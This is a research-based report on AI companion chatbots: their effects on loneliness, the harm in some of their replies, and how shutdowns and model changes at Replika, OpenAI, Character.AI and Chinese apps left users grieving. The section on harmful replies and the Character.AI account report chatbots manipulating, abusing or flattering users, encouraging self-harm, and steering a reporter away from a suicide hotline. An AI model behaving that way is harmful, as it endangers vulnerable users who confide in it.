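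No trial has tested that whole sequence, and one result is some evidence against it. Guingrich and Graziano assigned some people to use Replika and others to play word games. After one week and again after two, the Replika group wanted company more than the word-game group did, so the chatbot evidently hadn't satisfied that desire. The difference had disappeared by the end of the third week. Whether the earlier increase was good for the Replika users depends on what they did about it.

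Dependence and loneliness don't always go together. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of active companion users, found no direct relationship between session length and loneliness. The researchers sorted users into groups and named the two with the highest scores for problematic use "Lonely Moderate Users" and "Fulfilled Dependent Users". Someone in the second group might sincerely say they are fine, but could still lose a great deal if the company closed the app.

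Not every intense relationship lasts, either. Of the 439 people whom Zhang and colleagues reached again, 108 had stopped using Character.AI within about a year. Among those who kept using it, more described their chatbots in terms of companionship than at the start. We can learn little about Denise, who has stayed for fourteen months, from an average across both groups.

### Harmful replies

Questionnaires about loneliness can miss harm done in a single conversation. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2025) analysed 35,390 excerpts from Replika conversations that users had shared online. It sorts the chatbot's harmful behaviour into six kinds: relational transgressions (such as manipulation), harassment, verbal abuse, encouragement of self-harm, misinformation, and violations of privacy. It also distinguishes replies in which the chatbot does the harm itself, for instance by insulting the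 user, from those in which it encourages or goes along with something harmful the user has brought up. Replies that encourage or go along with harm are close to sycophancy, and a filter for abusive words would probably miss them.

The collection shows what kinds of messages Replika could write, but not how often it wrote them, because people post conversations that are funny, touching or shocking and rarely share routine chats about work. The excerpts also can't show how the replies affected users, some of whom will have laughed at messages that would frighten others.

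Removing every such reply wouldn't settle whether companions are good for people. Zhang and colleagues point out that a pattern of use can do harm even when no single exchange is harmful. Even if Callum's replies were kind, truthful and sensible every night for a year, Denise could still end the year with fewer friends.

### Who is most at risk?

Worries about companions centre on minors, isolated people and people in crisis. The evidence is thinner for these groups than for the average adult.

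The trials and year-long studies described here recruited adults or university students. For children, the evidence is mainly surveys of how many use companions, along with individual cases, including the deaths that have led to lawsuits. These cases show how serious the worst outcomes may be, but not how common they are or what would have happened without the chatbot. There are good reasons to be more careful with a 14-year-old than with Denise. For example, a 14-year-old has less experience of relationships to compare a companion with. But no trial has yet measured how the effects on children and adults differ.

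There is more research on isolated people, and its findings are mixed. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarises earlier studies as finding that companions can relieve isolated people's loneliness in the moment, but that heavy and dependent use can make it worse, particularly for those with little human support. Selection effects are most troublesome here, because isolation is both a reason to use a companion and the harm researchers are looking for. A high loneliness score may not predict who is most likely to become absorbed in a companion. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, participants who wanted company at that moment were more inclined to see Replika as human, but lonelier participants were not.

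Isolated people may also have the most to gain, especially from a chatbot that prepares them for human company. Axios describes a Stanford study in which autistic adults practised conversations with a chatbot called Noora and developed empathy skills that carried over to real interactions. Noora's designers built it for practice, so its success doesn't show that a romantic companion would have the same effect.

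The stakes are highest for people in crisis, for whom a single reply could matter more than a chatbot's average effect over a month. In one survey of Replika users, cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 3 percent reported that the app had helped stop them from killing themselves. Those users can't know for certain what they would have done without it, and families who blame a chatbot for a death face the same uncertainty. Both kinds of account deserve to be taken seriously, but they can't be combined into a net figure. The companies hold the conversations that would help researchers find out how often their products calm people and how often they make things worse.

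## How have companion relationships been ended?

Some users end the relationship by deleting their companion chatbot. The company that runs the app can also end the relationship, sometimes without shutting anything down. Discontinuation is the general term for any event that ends or seriously disrupts a user's relationship with a companion, whether the company, the user or outside circumstances cause it.

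### Replika removes erotic role-play

At the start of 2023, Replika's paid subscription cost about $70 a year and included erotic role-play, which its maker, Luka, had promoted with suggestive advertisements. On 2 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy, citing risks to children, since the app didn't check ages, and to emotionally fragile adults. Within days, users around the world found that their companions refused sexual role-play and changed the subject instead. Luka had not warned users, some of whom had treated their companions as spouses.

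The Italian order only partly explains what Luka did. It applied to one country and concerned personal data, so the company could have blocked Italian users or started checking ages. Instead, Luka filtered adult content for everyone, including adults who had paid for it. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, told Reuters that the company had never promised adult content. Subscribers who had seen the advertisements found that hard to accept.

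Users kept their companion's name, appearance and memories, but many felt that its personality was gone. In late March, after weeks of protest, Kuyda offered the 30 January version of the app to everyone who had joined before 1 February. People who joined later didn't get erotic role-play back. Luka launched a separate romance app, Blush, that summer.

The reversal took about seven weeks. It was possible because Luka still had the earlier version and could switch people back to it.

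### Soulmate closes

Soulmate, a smaller companion app from EvolveAI, shut down on 30 September 2023. Some of its users had come from Replika after the February change and lost a companion for the second time in a year.

Users of EvolveAI's companion app had about a week's notice before it closed. That gave them time for a last conversation and to copy their chats, pictures and the companion's written description, which some people used to rebuild the companion on another app. The rest of the companion depended on EvolveAI's servers and was lost when they shut down. The company's reasons for closing the app are poorly documented, and the app didn't come back.

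### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o twice

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu of models the same day, without giving users advance notice. It presented GPT-5 as an upgrade that would also save people from choosing between models. Users who had a companion in ChatGPT kept their chats and saved memories, but a different model now wrote the replies, and many found it colder.

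Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered complaints on Reddit the next day, and within days the company let paying subscribers, but not free users, choose GPT-4o again. Altman also promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired the model.

Subscribers got GPT-4o back, but in September OpenAI began sending some sensitive or emotional messages to a stricter model, regardless of which model the user had selected. Someone telling GPT-4o about a terrible night might therefore receive one reply from the stricter model and the next from GPT-4o.

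On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day before Valentine's Day. This gave users 15 days' notice. OpenAI said it was removing GPT-4o because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. It acknowledged that some people preferred the model's warmth and pointed them to new settings for adjusting the tone of its successors.

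The 0.1 percent figure makes the group sound smaller than it was. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1 percent was probably several hundred thousand people. Most users couldn't have chosen GPT-4o, because OpenAI offered it only to subscribers. If one user in twenty had a subscription, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those with access. Not all the people who still used GPT-4o were attached to a companion. Some just liked how it wrote fiction.

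OpenAI had other reasons to retire the model. It had described GPT-4o as overly flattering, and families had sued the company over conversations with the model. Users protested again in February, but this time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision.

Chats and memories stayed in users' accounts, as they had in August. OpenAI also kept GPT-4o available for the time being to developers, who pay by the amount of text they process. A user with some technical skill could therefore build a basic companion around the old model, though most people can't do that in 15 days. The notice was a clear improvement on August's, but few people who had relied on Altman's promise of plenty of notice would have thought he kept it.

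### Character.AI excludes teenagers

According to Harrison Dupré's *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (2026), Character.AI was popular with children from its earliest days and presented itself as safe for anyone aged 13 or over. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had killed himself after months of intimate conversations with its characters. Harrison Dupré and colleagues at Futurism then found characters devoted to suicide, including one that discouraged a reporter from contacting a real suicide hotline.

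On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit as the date approached. Teenagers could still use characters to make videos and stories. The company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than its competitors', according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

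This was the only major withdrawal that reduced use gradually before ending it, and the only one that left the characters unchanged. A 16-year-old who had talked to one for a year could still see it on the site and knew that adults were talking to it.

Character.AI has kept the restriction, but 40 state attorneys general pointed out in a court filing a year later that the company's limits were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

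### Three Chinese companies withdraw their companions

Tencent's Yuanbao, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen are Chinese general AI assistants that each had a feature for building and talking to custom characters. In late June and early July 2026, all three companies said they would remove the feature, according to Maynard's *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots*. Tencent removed it on 30 June, and the other two did so on 15 July, the day new national rules on human-like AI took effect.

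Some English-language readers misread the news as a retreat from AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The Chinese companies were withdrawing only companion characters, but Maynard explains that they use the same word for both.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many companions disappeared. Doubao alone had more than 8 million custom characters in May 2024, when it had 26 million monthly users, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). By June 2026 it had 382 million monthly users, but ByteDance hadn't updated the character count.

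The companies had known the date since 10 April, when five government agencies issued the rules, but Tencent's users had only days' notice, and Alibaba's and ByteDance's had perhaps two weeks. Alibaba's Qwen offered nothing further after 15 July. Doubao gave people three months to move their characters to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, before permanently deleting the characters on 15 October.

The longest transfer period that any company offered was three months. But the two apps' servers aren't connected, and users suspected that a character would not be the same after the move. They had some reason to, since a transfer that includes only a character's description loses most of the companion.

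*Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, describes Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days and never said goodbye. "It was like we were forced to be separated by our parents," she said. She found ByteDance's replacement app no substitute.

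A 24-year-old postgraduate in Kunming, also surnamed Li and possibly the same woman, told Sixth Tone about her Doubao companion, Scaramouche, a character from the video game *Genshin Impact*. At one point she talked to Scaramouche for more than five hours a day, including on the walk home from her lab at night. She said she could understand the business and regulatory reasons for the shutdown but not the blunt way the company carried it out.

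Another user, surnamed Chen, had built a Doubao character based on her ex-boyfriend. She entered his background and turns of phrase, uploaded recordings of his voice, and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with the character. When the shutdown came, she joined a group campaigning for users' rights, moved her data to Maoxiang, and paid another platform for a new version of him, but neither replacement felt the same.

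Chen's case makes it hard to call the shutdown simply good or bad. She said she had become addicted, and that the character had made her cling to the past instead of moving on. A regulator worried about emotional dependence would have had users like her in mind. Yet she grieved when the character disappeared, and said she would gladly pay to have the feature back.

Some users uploaded their chat histories to different apps, deleted the old apps in protest, or urged people to call the authorities and the companies to complain. Some suspected that the government's real aim was to get women to have more children. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, told the Associated Press that any app that keeps women from giving birth gets banned. The AP report gives no evidence for this suspicion, and an official newspaper had cited concerns about mental health and real-life relationships.

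### Did the Chinese rules require it?

Press reports generally describe the companies as complying with the rules, which suggests that they had no choice. The wording of the rules gives this some support. They forbid services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships", in Sixth Tone's translation, or that aim to replace social interaction. Given those rules, a ByteDance lawyer who learned about users like Li, who spent five hours a day on the feature, might well have advised closing it.

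But the rules don't ban companions for adults. Maynard's personal blog post, which sets out the provisions clearly, describes a ban on virtual companions and virtual relatives for minors, and duties for companies that offer emotional chatbots to anyone else. Those duties would make little sense if every such service were illegal.

ByteDance itself probably did not think the rules prohibited apps devoted to AI characters and stories, because it sent Doubao's users to one called Maoxiang. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that she doubted the rules would substantially derail companion services, because companies were working on alternatives.

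The three companies probably chose to withdraw the feature, under pressure, because that was the easiest way to comply. Keeping it would have meant identifying minors and checking millions of user-written characters. Shanghai's internet regulator had already removed more than 14,000 such characters in one enforcement campaign. The fines are small for companies of this size, but regulators can also order a company to stop a service, and none of the three would want to risk that for a side feature in its main AI app. A company whose whole business was companions would have had far more reason to do the extra work.

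Luka responded similarly to the Italian order. In both countries, a regulator raised a concern, mainly about minors and vulnerable people, and companies responded by withdrawing features from all their users. The regulators didn't order this, but they could have predicted it, since withdrawing a feature costs a company much less than making it safe.

### Character.AI goes bankrupt

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. Investors had valued the company at more than a billion dollars in March 2023. In a sworn declaration, its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed legal costs, difficulty making a profit, and potential investors' worries about lawsuits, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What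 Happens Now to Your User Data?*. Adams also told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company. Another court filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), describes AI entertainment as "costly to develop and grow".

Character.ai had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of two hours a day on the platform. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told them that it would keep the platform running while it looked for a buyer, and would wind it down if no buyer wanted to continue it. Subscriptions would continue, and users could export their data or delete their accounts. Users learned that their characters might disappear, but not when. The company hoped to finish the sale by late November or early December.

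Disney, the first bidder, offered $20 million to license some of the company's technology but had no interest in keeping the characters going. The deal excluded users' chats. In 2025, Disney had sent the company a legal demand over unauthorised use of Disney characters. Disney was the stalking horse, the initial bidder whose offer sets the minimum for a bankruptcy auction.

A second bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, wanted the platform itself. The company was formed on 13 November, and Character.AI chose it as lead bidder the next day (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). It offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on certain liabilities. Character.AI first asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer confidential, but later disclosed it as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Constantin, 2026,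 *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). A judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder on 24 November.

By then 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, had objected. The sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors, along with internet addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had given users it flagged. Some of the chats were with "therapist" characters and dealt with self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. Character.AI's privacy policy had told users it did not sell personal information for money. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow that policy. Nor would it have to honour requests to delete data, according to Duncan (2026) in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*.

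The court also ordered an independent privacy expert, called a consumer privacy ombudsman, to review and report on any sale of user data before it goes through. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) attributes this to North Carolina's attorney general.

At the auction on 1 December, Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid worth more than $32 million, or less than $3 per monthly user. This was over three times its opening offer. Disney won its licence for $20 million. The sale also includes the AI models. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company rejected reports that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said the new owner would keep the platform running and users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories without interruption.

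For an adult with a companion on Character.AI, a transfer to the buyer would be much better than a shutdown, and better than what Doubao's users got, because the whole companion would move. The companion might not stay the same for long, because the new owner could change it just as the old one could. The company also describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards, which is weaker than a contract that requires them.

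The sale also sets users' interest in privacy against their interest in keeping their companions. The states asked the court to exclude, at a minimum, children's conversations and other sensitive information. For someone who has confided in a character for two years, that sensitive information is most of what makes the character theirs. Withholding those chats from the buyer would protect the user's privacy but erase the companion's memory. Asking each user would avoid the problem, though it would cause some delay. Users who wanted their companion to continue could agree to the transfer, and the company could delete the other users' chats.

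Under-18s don't face that choice. Their accounts and data will not go to Smirks and Pangs, so teenagers who lost open-ended chat in 2025 stand to lose what remained of their accounts. The states object to the sale of any chat that a user wrote as a minor, but the company's promise covers the accounts of people who are under 18 now. Chats that a 19-year-old wrote at 16 may therefore be sold.

As of 5 December 2026, the sale was not final. The court had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete both deals around the end of the month. If the sale to Smirks and Pangs fails, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform.

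### The cases compared

Only two of these withdrawals were reversed, Replika's in 2023 and OpenAI's in August 2025. Both companies had acted without notice, faced immediate protests, and could still switch the old version back on. Luka, Replika's maker, restored it only for existing users, and OpenAI only for paying users. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but users can probably get a companion back more easily if the company has only switched it off than if it has deleted it.

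The table counts notice from the company's announcement to the day users lost access.

| Kind | Case | Notice | What users could keep | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature removed | Replika, February 2023 | None | Everything except erotic role-play | Yes, in March, for those who joined before 1 February |
| Feature removed | Yuanbao, June 2026 | Days | Any copies they had made | No |
| Feature removed | Qwen, July 2026 | About two weeks at most | Any copies they had made | No |
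| Feature removed | Doubao, July 2026 | About two weeks, then three months to transfer | Characters moved to Maoxiang | No |
| Model replaced | GPT-4o, August 2025 | None | Chats and memories | Yes, within days, for subscribers |
| Model replaced | GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days | Chats and memories | No |
| Group excluded | Character.AI under-18s, November 2025 | 27 days, with a falling time limit | Videos and stories with characters | No |
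| Service closed | Soulmate, September 2023 | About a week | Any copies they had made | No |
| Owner insolvent | Character.AI, October 2026 | Open-ended; service still running | Accounts, characters and chats for adults, if the court approves the sale | Not yet decided |

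## What does losing a companion do to users?

After Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika in February 2023, the moderators of a Reddit forum for its users posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. Most of the evidence about how losing a companion affects people comes from forums like that one. This evidence leaves little doubt that some users grieve, but it is much less informative about how many do, how badly the grief affects them and how long it lasts.

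### What users expect to feel

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, asked Replika users about a companion they still had. In the first survey, 101 people from Reddit forums compared Replika with the people and products in their lives. They felt closer to it than to anyone except a close family member. They were also more satisfied with it than with a close friend, and more confident that they could count on it when things went wrong. But they felt about as close to the apps and brands they used as to their colleagues and acquaintances, so many of them may have been fairly solitary.

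In a second survey, 120 Replika users imagined that their companion had ceased to exist, and did the same for a pet, a car, a voice assistant, and their favourite app, brand and game character. They rated how disappointed they would be by each loss and how much they would mourn it. They expected to be as disappointed by losing Replika as by losing their favourite app (both scored 75 out of 100), but to mourn Replika more. Its mourning score was 64, second only to a pet's 75, while a favourite brand scored 47.

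Two surveys of Replika users reached very different people, depending on where the researchers posted the link. Replika's chief executive helped them post the second survey on the company's official forum and chat channel. Its respondents were 51 years old on average, compared with 31 in the first.

People also may not accurately predict how losing a companion will affect them. Psychologists have often found that people overestimate how bad they will feel, and for how long, after events such as a breakup. Denise might dread losing Callum and then get over it in two weeks, or she might realize how much she relied on him only when she wanted to talk to him at night and couldn't.

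### What users wrote when it happened

*Mourning the loss of AI companions*, the published version of this research (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), covers 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two changes: Replika's removal of erotic role-play, and OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Boles gives the main results.

| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
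| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

The increase was about twice as large for Replika, as expected, since most people on a ChatGPT forum have no companion to lose. Users of both products wrote that the chatbot was gone or had become someone else. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, signs of poor mental health and pleas for the old version were more common among users who wrote about the chatbot as a partner they were attached to.

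The mental health figures are shares of the posts that already expressed attachment-related loss, so they don't show that one Replika user in five had a crisis. The earlier working paper, which analysed 12,793 Replika posts, gives a better sense of scale. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 before the change to 63 after it. Their share of all posts rose fivefold, from 0.13 percent to 0.65 percent, or about one post in 150. Over the same weeks, 321 posts mentioned a refund.

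Software picked out these posts by their wording, and a phrase like "can't cope" may be a figure of speech, so the researchers read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious mental health problems. Only 34 explicitly described such problems, but 32 of those blamed the changes to Replika. Of another 100 posts that the software had labelled sad, 65 clearly expressed sadness, and 40 of those linked it to losing the companion altogether. The software evidently overcounted distress, though most of the distress it correctly identified concerned the companion.

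Neither the time of year nor a general dislike of updates explains why forum posts became more negative after Replika's February 2023 update. De Freitas and colleagues found that the average daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after 3 February 2023. Over the same weeks in 2022, it fell by 1 point. After another update, which added a feature called Ask Replika in June 2023, it fell by 4 points.

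These comparisons can't show that the typical user felt worse, because the mix of people posting may have changed. The forums grew from 93 posts a day to 374. If ten furious users each start posting five times a day, a forum becomes much more negative even if nobody else's mood has changed.

The size of the increase is less certain than the fact that it happened. Judging by the working paper's daily averages, negative posts rose from about 25 percent to 38 percent of the total, but the published paper gives a starting figure of 13 percent. The published analysis covers more posts and may have classified them differently. In both papers, well over half of the posts after the change were not negative. Some of the cheerful posts made fun of the companion or fondly recalled what it used to be like.

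### Nineteen disruptions compared

Replika and GPT-4o are the most notorious cases, so they may be unusually bad. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 disruptions on 19 platforms and analyses 19 of the disruptions, those with enough data. The researchers collected about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each disruption to 14 days after it. For each day, they used software to estimate how many expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and to score the emotional tone of language related to grief. They also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, to account for events that changed the mood across Reddit.

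After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5 percent, though this estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with no increase. The odds rose by 10.1 percent for anxiety and 5.8 percent for stress, and there was no clear average change in depression or loneliness. These increases are relative, so if the software had been flagging 20 posts in every 1,000 for suicidal thoughts, it would flag about 22 after a disruption.

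The type of disruption made more difference. Serious disruptions removed or severely restricted something the relationship depended on, such as the companion itself, the model behind it or a kind of intimacy. Minor ones were closer to inconveniences, such as the loss of an iPhone app when the website still worked. Compared with minor disruptions, serious ones multiplied the odds of suicidal expression by a further 1.46 and the odds of loneliness by a further 1.35. Loneliness also rose more when the company had offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations. Oddly, grief-related language was more positive after serious disruptions, perhaps because people were writing fondly about what they had lost.

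Such comparisons are fragile because they rest on only 19 events. For most kinds of change, Do and colleagues also included only those that users had visibly objected to, so their average describes changes that upset people, not updates in general. The software used to detect suicidal thoughts was trained on word patterns from a forum for suicidal people. Users often write that a company has killed their companion, and the software may wrongly flag some of those posts as suicidal.

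### When the companion seems to be someone else

Denise would be annoyed if an update made her chatbot, Callum, slower. De Freitas and colleagues think that she would mourn only if he no longer seemed to be Callum, a change they call identity discontinuity. The idea comes from research on how people decide whether someone is still the same person. Changes in morals or personality affect that decision more than lost memories do, and people judge relatives with neurodegenerative diseases in much the same way. If this carries over to chatbots, Denise would be more likely to still see him as Callum if he forgot the row at Easter than if he lost interest in her.

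In one experiment, 320 users of companion apps imagined that their app had been updated. Some read that their companion was now cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together, and others read that nothing had changed. Among those who weren't offered the old version back, participants rated how much they would mourn at an average of 51 out of 100 for the cold companion and 8 for the unchanged one.

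Another experiment, with 302 users, tested updates that improved the companion. One update made it better at understanding language. Another let it talk to more than 8,000 other users at once and be deeply in love with over 600 of them, an idea borrowed from the film *Her*.

| Imagined update | Identity discontinuity | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 | 14 |
| Understands language better | 46 | 21 |
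| Loves 600 other users | 57 | 40 |

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that even an improvement can cause mourning if it damages the relationship. That seems right, but the change in the companion's identity appears to be only part of the explanation. People apparently mind mattering less to a companion much more than they mind it becoming different. Better language skills made the companion seem 27 points less like itself but raised mourning by only 8 points. The 600 rivals increased that discontinuity by just 11 more points but added 19 points of mourning.

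Users also rated identity and mourning at the same time, just after reading an invented scenario. The experiments show that the type of change affects what people expect to feel, but they are weaker evidence that a sense of lost identity causes the feeling.

### Who did it, and can anyone undo it?

*"Death" of a Chatbot* tries to explain why two people can react very differently to the same update. For the paper, researchers at the MIT Media Lab gathered 307,717 posts from five Reddit forums, used an OpenAI model to pick out those about the end or disruption of a relationship, and analysed about 800 by hand.

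The paper's conclusions rest on those 800. It also mentions more than 80,000 posts about endings, but the model picked those out, and the count is probably far too high. When the researchers read 500 random posts themselves, they judged only 10 percent relevant, which would mean about 31,000 in the whole collection.

Many users thought of the companion as separate from the technology that produced it. One wrote that a companion had started on GPT and was now "running in Kindroid", another company's app. Someone who thinks this way can still love the companion while being furious with the company.

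Suppose a new model makes Denise's companion, Callum, stiff and formal. She might believe that the company has restricted him and that the real Callum is still there. Users who saw the change this way tended to ask for help getting around the restrictions, or tried to rebuild the companion elsewhere from old chats. Denise might instead decide that Callum himself has changed. Users who wrote about the change that way were more likely to look back on the relationship and say what they missed. A small minority regarded the companion and the model as the same thing. One of them had an "AI family" in GPT-4o and had concluded that GPT-5 could inherit their memories without being them.

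Beliefs about whether the loss was final mattered in a similar way. Users who thought they could reverse it kept trying, sometimes long after they had stopped enjoying the attempts. One user repeatedly restored a companion from saved letters and conversations, knowing each time that "she will glitch, and die again", and called this an addiction. Users who thought the relationship was over more often found another companion or something else to do. Users' wording did not reliably show which group they belonged to, since some who described a death later reported a partial reincarnation on Google's Gemini.

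People who wrote about a companion as a person, with a name and a pronoun other than "it", expressed more intense grief than those who wrote about it as a tool. The researchers judged both the grief and the view of the companion from the same posts, and a heartbroken user is unlikely to write "it", so this finding is less informative than it sounds.

Users who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find it easiest to move on, even when it hurt. One had realised through conversations with a companion that she was transgender, came out in her offline life, and then left because she didn't want to hide in a digital space. She knew who had ended the relationship and why. (People who choose to leave may also be the ones who were ready to.)

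The paper's own summary complicates its argument. It lists repeated attempts at repair as a common response in all seven patterns of user experience, including those in which users thought the loss was permanent or had ended the relationship themselves. The differences between the patterns are therefore tendencies at most. The direction of cause is also unclear. Denise might struggle to let go because she believes Callum is trapped, or she might believe it because she can't bear to let go.

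### Mourning a companion that still answers

The family therapist Pauline Boss uses the term ambiguous loss for a loss without a clear end, because the person is neither fully present nor fully gone. The relatives of a missing soldier don't know whether to mourn or wait. Someone whose husband has dementia may miss him while sitting next to him.

Users of Soulmate, an app that closed in September 2023, had a much clearer ending. Jaime Banks, who studies relationships between people and machines, collected written accounts from 58 of them in the days before and after the shutdown. Most described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death. Some compared it to losing a close friend or the love of their life, according to Syracuse University, where Banks works. But they knew the date in advance, and many talked with their companion about what was going to happen. Users also organised digital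 funerals.

If Denise's app closed like that, she could say goodbye to Callum on the last night, and the next day she could no longer check on him. If the company replaced the model instead, the app would still have his face, his name and his notes about her sister, but his replies wouldn't sound like him. A good reply would give her hope that he was coming back, and the next might take it away. It would be hard to mourn him while he was still asking how her shift went, and starting again with another companion might feel like walking out on him.

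Users can also reasonably hope to get a lost companion back. Luka and OpenAI both restored the old version for some users, Luka after about seven weeks. A Replika user who accepted the loss after a month would have given up before the old version returned. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o again in 2026, users had already seen protest work once. Fortune (2026) describes some trying to persuade the company again and others trying to preserve the model themselves.

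The psychologists Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut describe healthy grieving as moving back and forth between facing the loss and getting on with life. *"Death" of a Chatbot* uses their account to explain users' repeated attempts to repair their companions. Someone who spends every evening adjusting a companion's instructions keeps facing the loss and has little time left for anything else.

Users can end up in this position even when nobody has officially changed their companion. In Pataranutaporn and colleagues' study of a forum for people with AI partners, 22 percent of the discussions about models concerned personalities that seemed to drift while the version stayed the same. De Freitas suggests that when a companion's support becomes unreliable, users may grow anxious about the relationship and want more reassurance, as children do with an inconsistent parent. Nobody seems to have tested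 this, but if it is true, a bad update could strengthen some users' attachment.

These findings make it plausible that a changed companion can be harder to mourn than a vanished one, but they don't show that it usually is, because the studies don't compare the two losses directly. A shutdown can be ambiguous too. Most of the people Banks heard from coped by saving the persona so they could recreate it on another platform, which left them to decide whether the new one was really the same. A changed companion can also be close enough to the old one that the user doesn't feel a loss. One member of the forum for AI partners was sure that they and their companion had "never lost each other" in the move from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

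### Grief that other people dismiss

Denise is experiencing what the grief researcher Kenneth Doka calls disenfranchised grief, meaning grief over a loss that other people don't accept as real. When someone's mother dies, colleagues send a card and expect that person to be absent for a while. Denise's colleagues don't know that Callum exists, and some would laugh if she told them why she was upset.

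Users who lost GPT-4o in August 2025 faced plenty of scorn from other users. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* describes Reddit users who preferred GPT-5 dismissing the critics as "people so lonely and unloved they turn to AI for companionship" and treating coding as the real use of the product and conversation as frivolous.

Emotional attachment explains only part of the protest over GPT-4o, and not every angry post was a sign of grief. Lai (2026) studied the campaign to bring the model back in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. About 27 percent of the 1,482 posts in the study showed emotional attachment, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. Individual complaints became a collective protest mainly because OpenAI gave users no choice about the switch.

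Banks worries about users who do grieve, telling Syracuse University that if others don't recognise the loss, "people may be going through deep grief with no support". Users find support largely in forums with others in the same position. Members comfort each other there, but they also trade methods for getting a companion back, which could keep some of them trying.

Hollis (2026), in *Tinged with Heartbreak*, describes one such loss in detail. A software update corrupted Xander, the Replika companion of a middle-aged autistic businesswoman whom the study calls Andrea. Hollis found her through a Replika forum in May 2025 and corresponded with her until October. A single self-reported case can't show how common her experience is, but it makes it harder to assume that the people who grieve for chatbots are all teenagers or have nothing else in their lives.

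Naming the experience of losing a chatbot companion may help a little. Donard and Ribeiro (2026) propose a name in *Technological mourning after AI updates*, their study of the temporary removal of GPT-4o. People can recognise a user's grief without believing that the chatbot was a person, just as they can console someone whose dog has died without knowing what the dog understood.

### Do people recover?

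For nearly a month, the Replika forums stayed more negative than before the change on all but one of the days that De Freitas and colleagues tested. Their data end a few weeks before Luka restored the old version. Do and colleagues followed each forum for only two weeks. After an average disruption, expressions of stress declined at a rate that would erase the initial rise in about two weeks, though the estimate is imprecise. They found no equally clear average decline in anxiety or suicidal thoughts, but anxiety fell faster after more serious disruptions.

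A forum can also calm down without anyone feeling better. The most upset users may have cancelled their subscriptions and stopped posting, or moved to another app's forum. Researchers who count posts can't tell whether a user who stopped posting has recovered, given up or become too depressed to write, or how anyone was doing before the loss. De Freitas told Boles that differences between people, such as having fewer friends offline, may explain part of the reaction, and that he suspects the design of the apps explains the rest.

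Less is known about children. Moxie, a companion robot for children aged five to ten, stopped working normally after its maker ran out of money. In *RIP Moxie*, Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) argue from this case that companies often design the start of such relationships carefully but give far less attention to the end. According to Do and colleagues, the study documented emotional distress after the robot's loss and a substantial emotional and technical burden on families.

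Research on the most recent losses has barely begun. Most studies of GPT-4o concern its brief disappearance in August 2025, not its final retirement in February 2026. The events compiled by Do and colleagues end in May 2026, before three Chinese companies withdrew their companions that summer. Information about those users comes mainly from press interviews, and journalists have good reason to choose people with striking stories.

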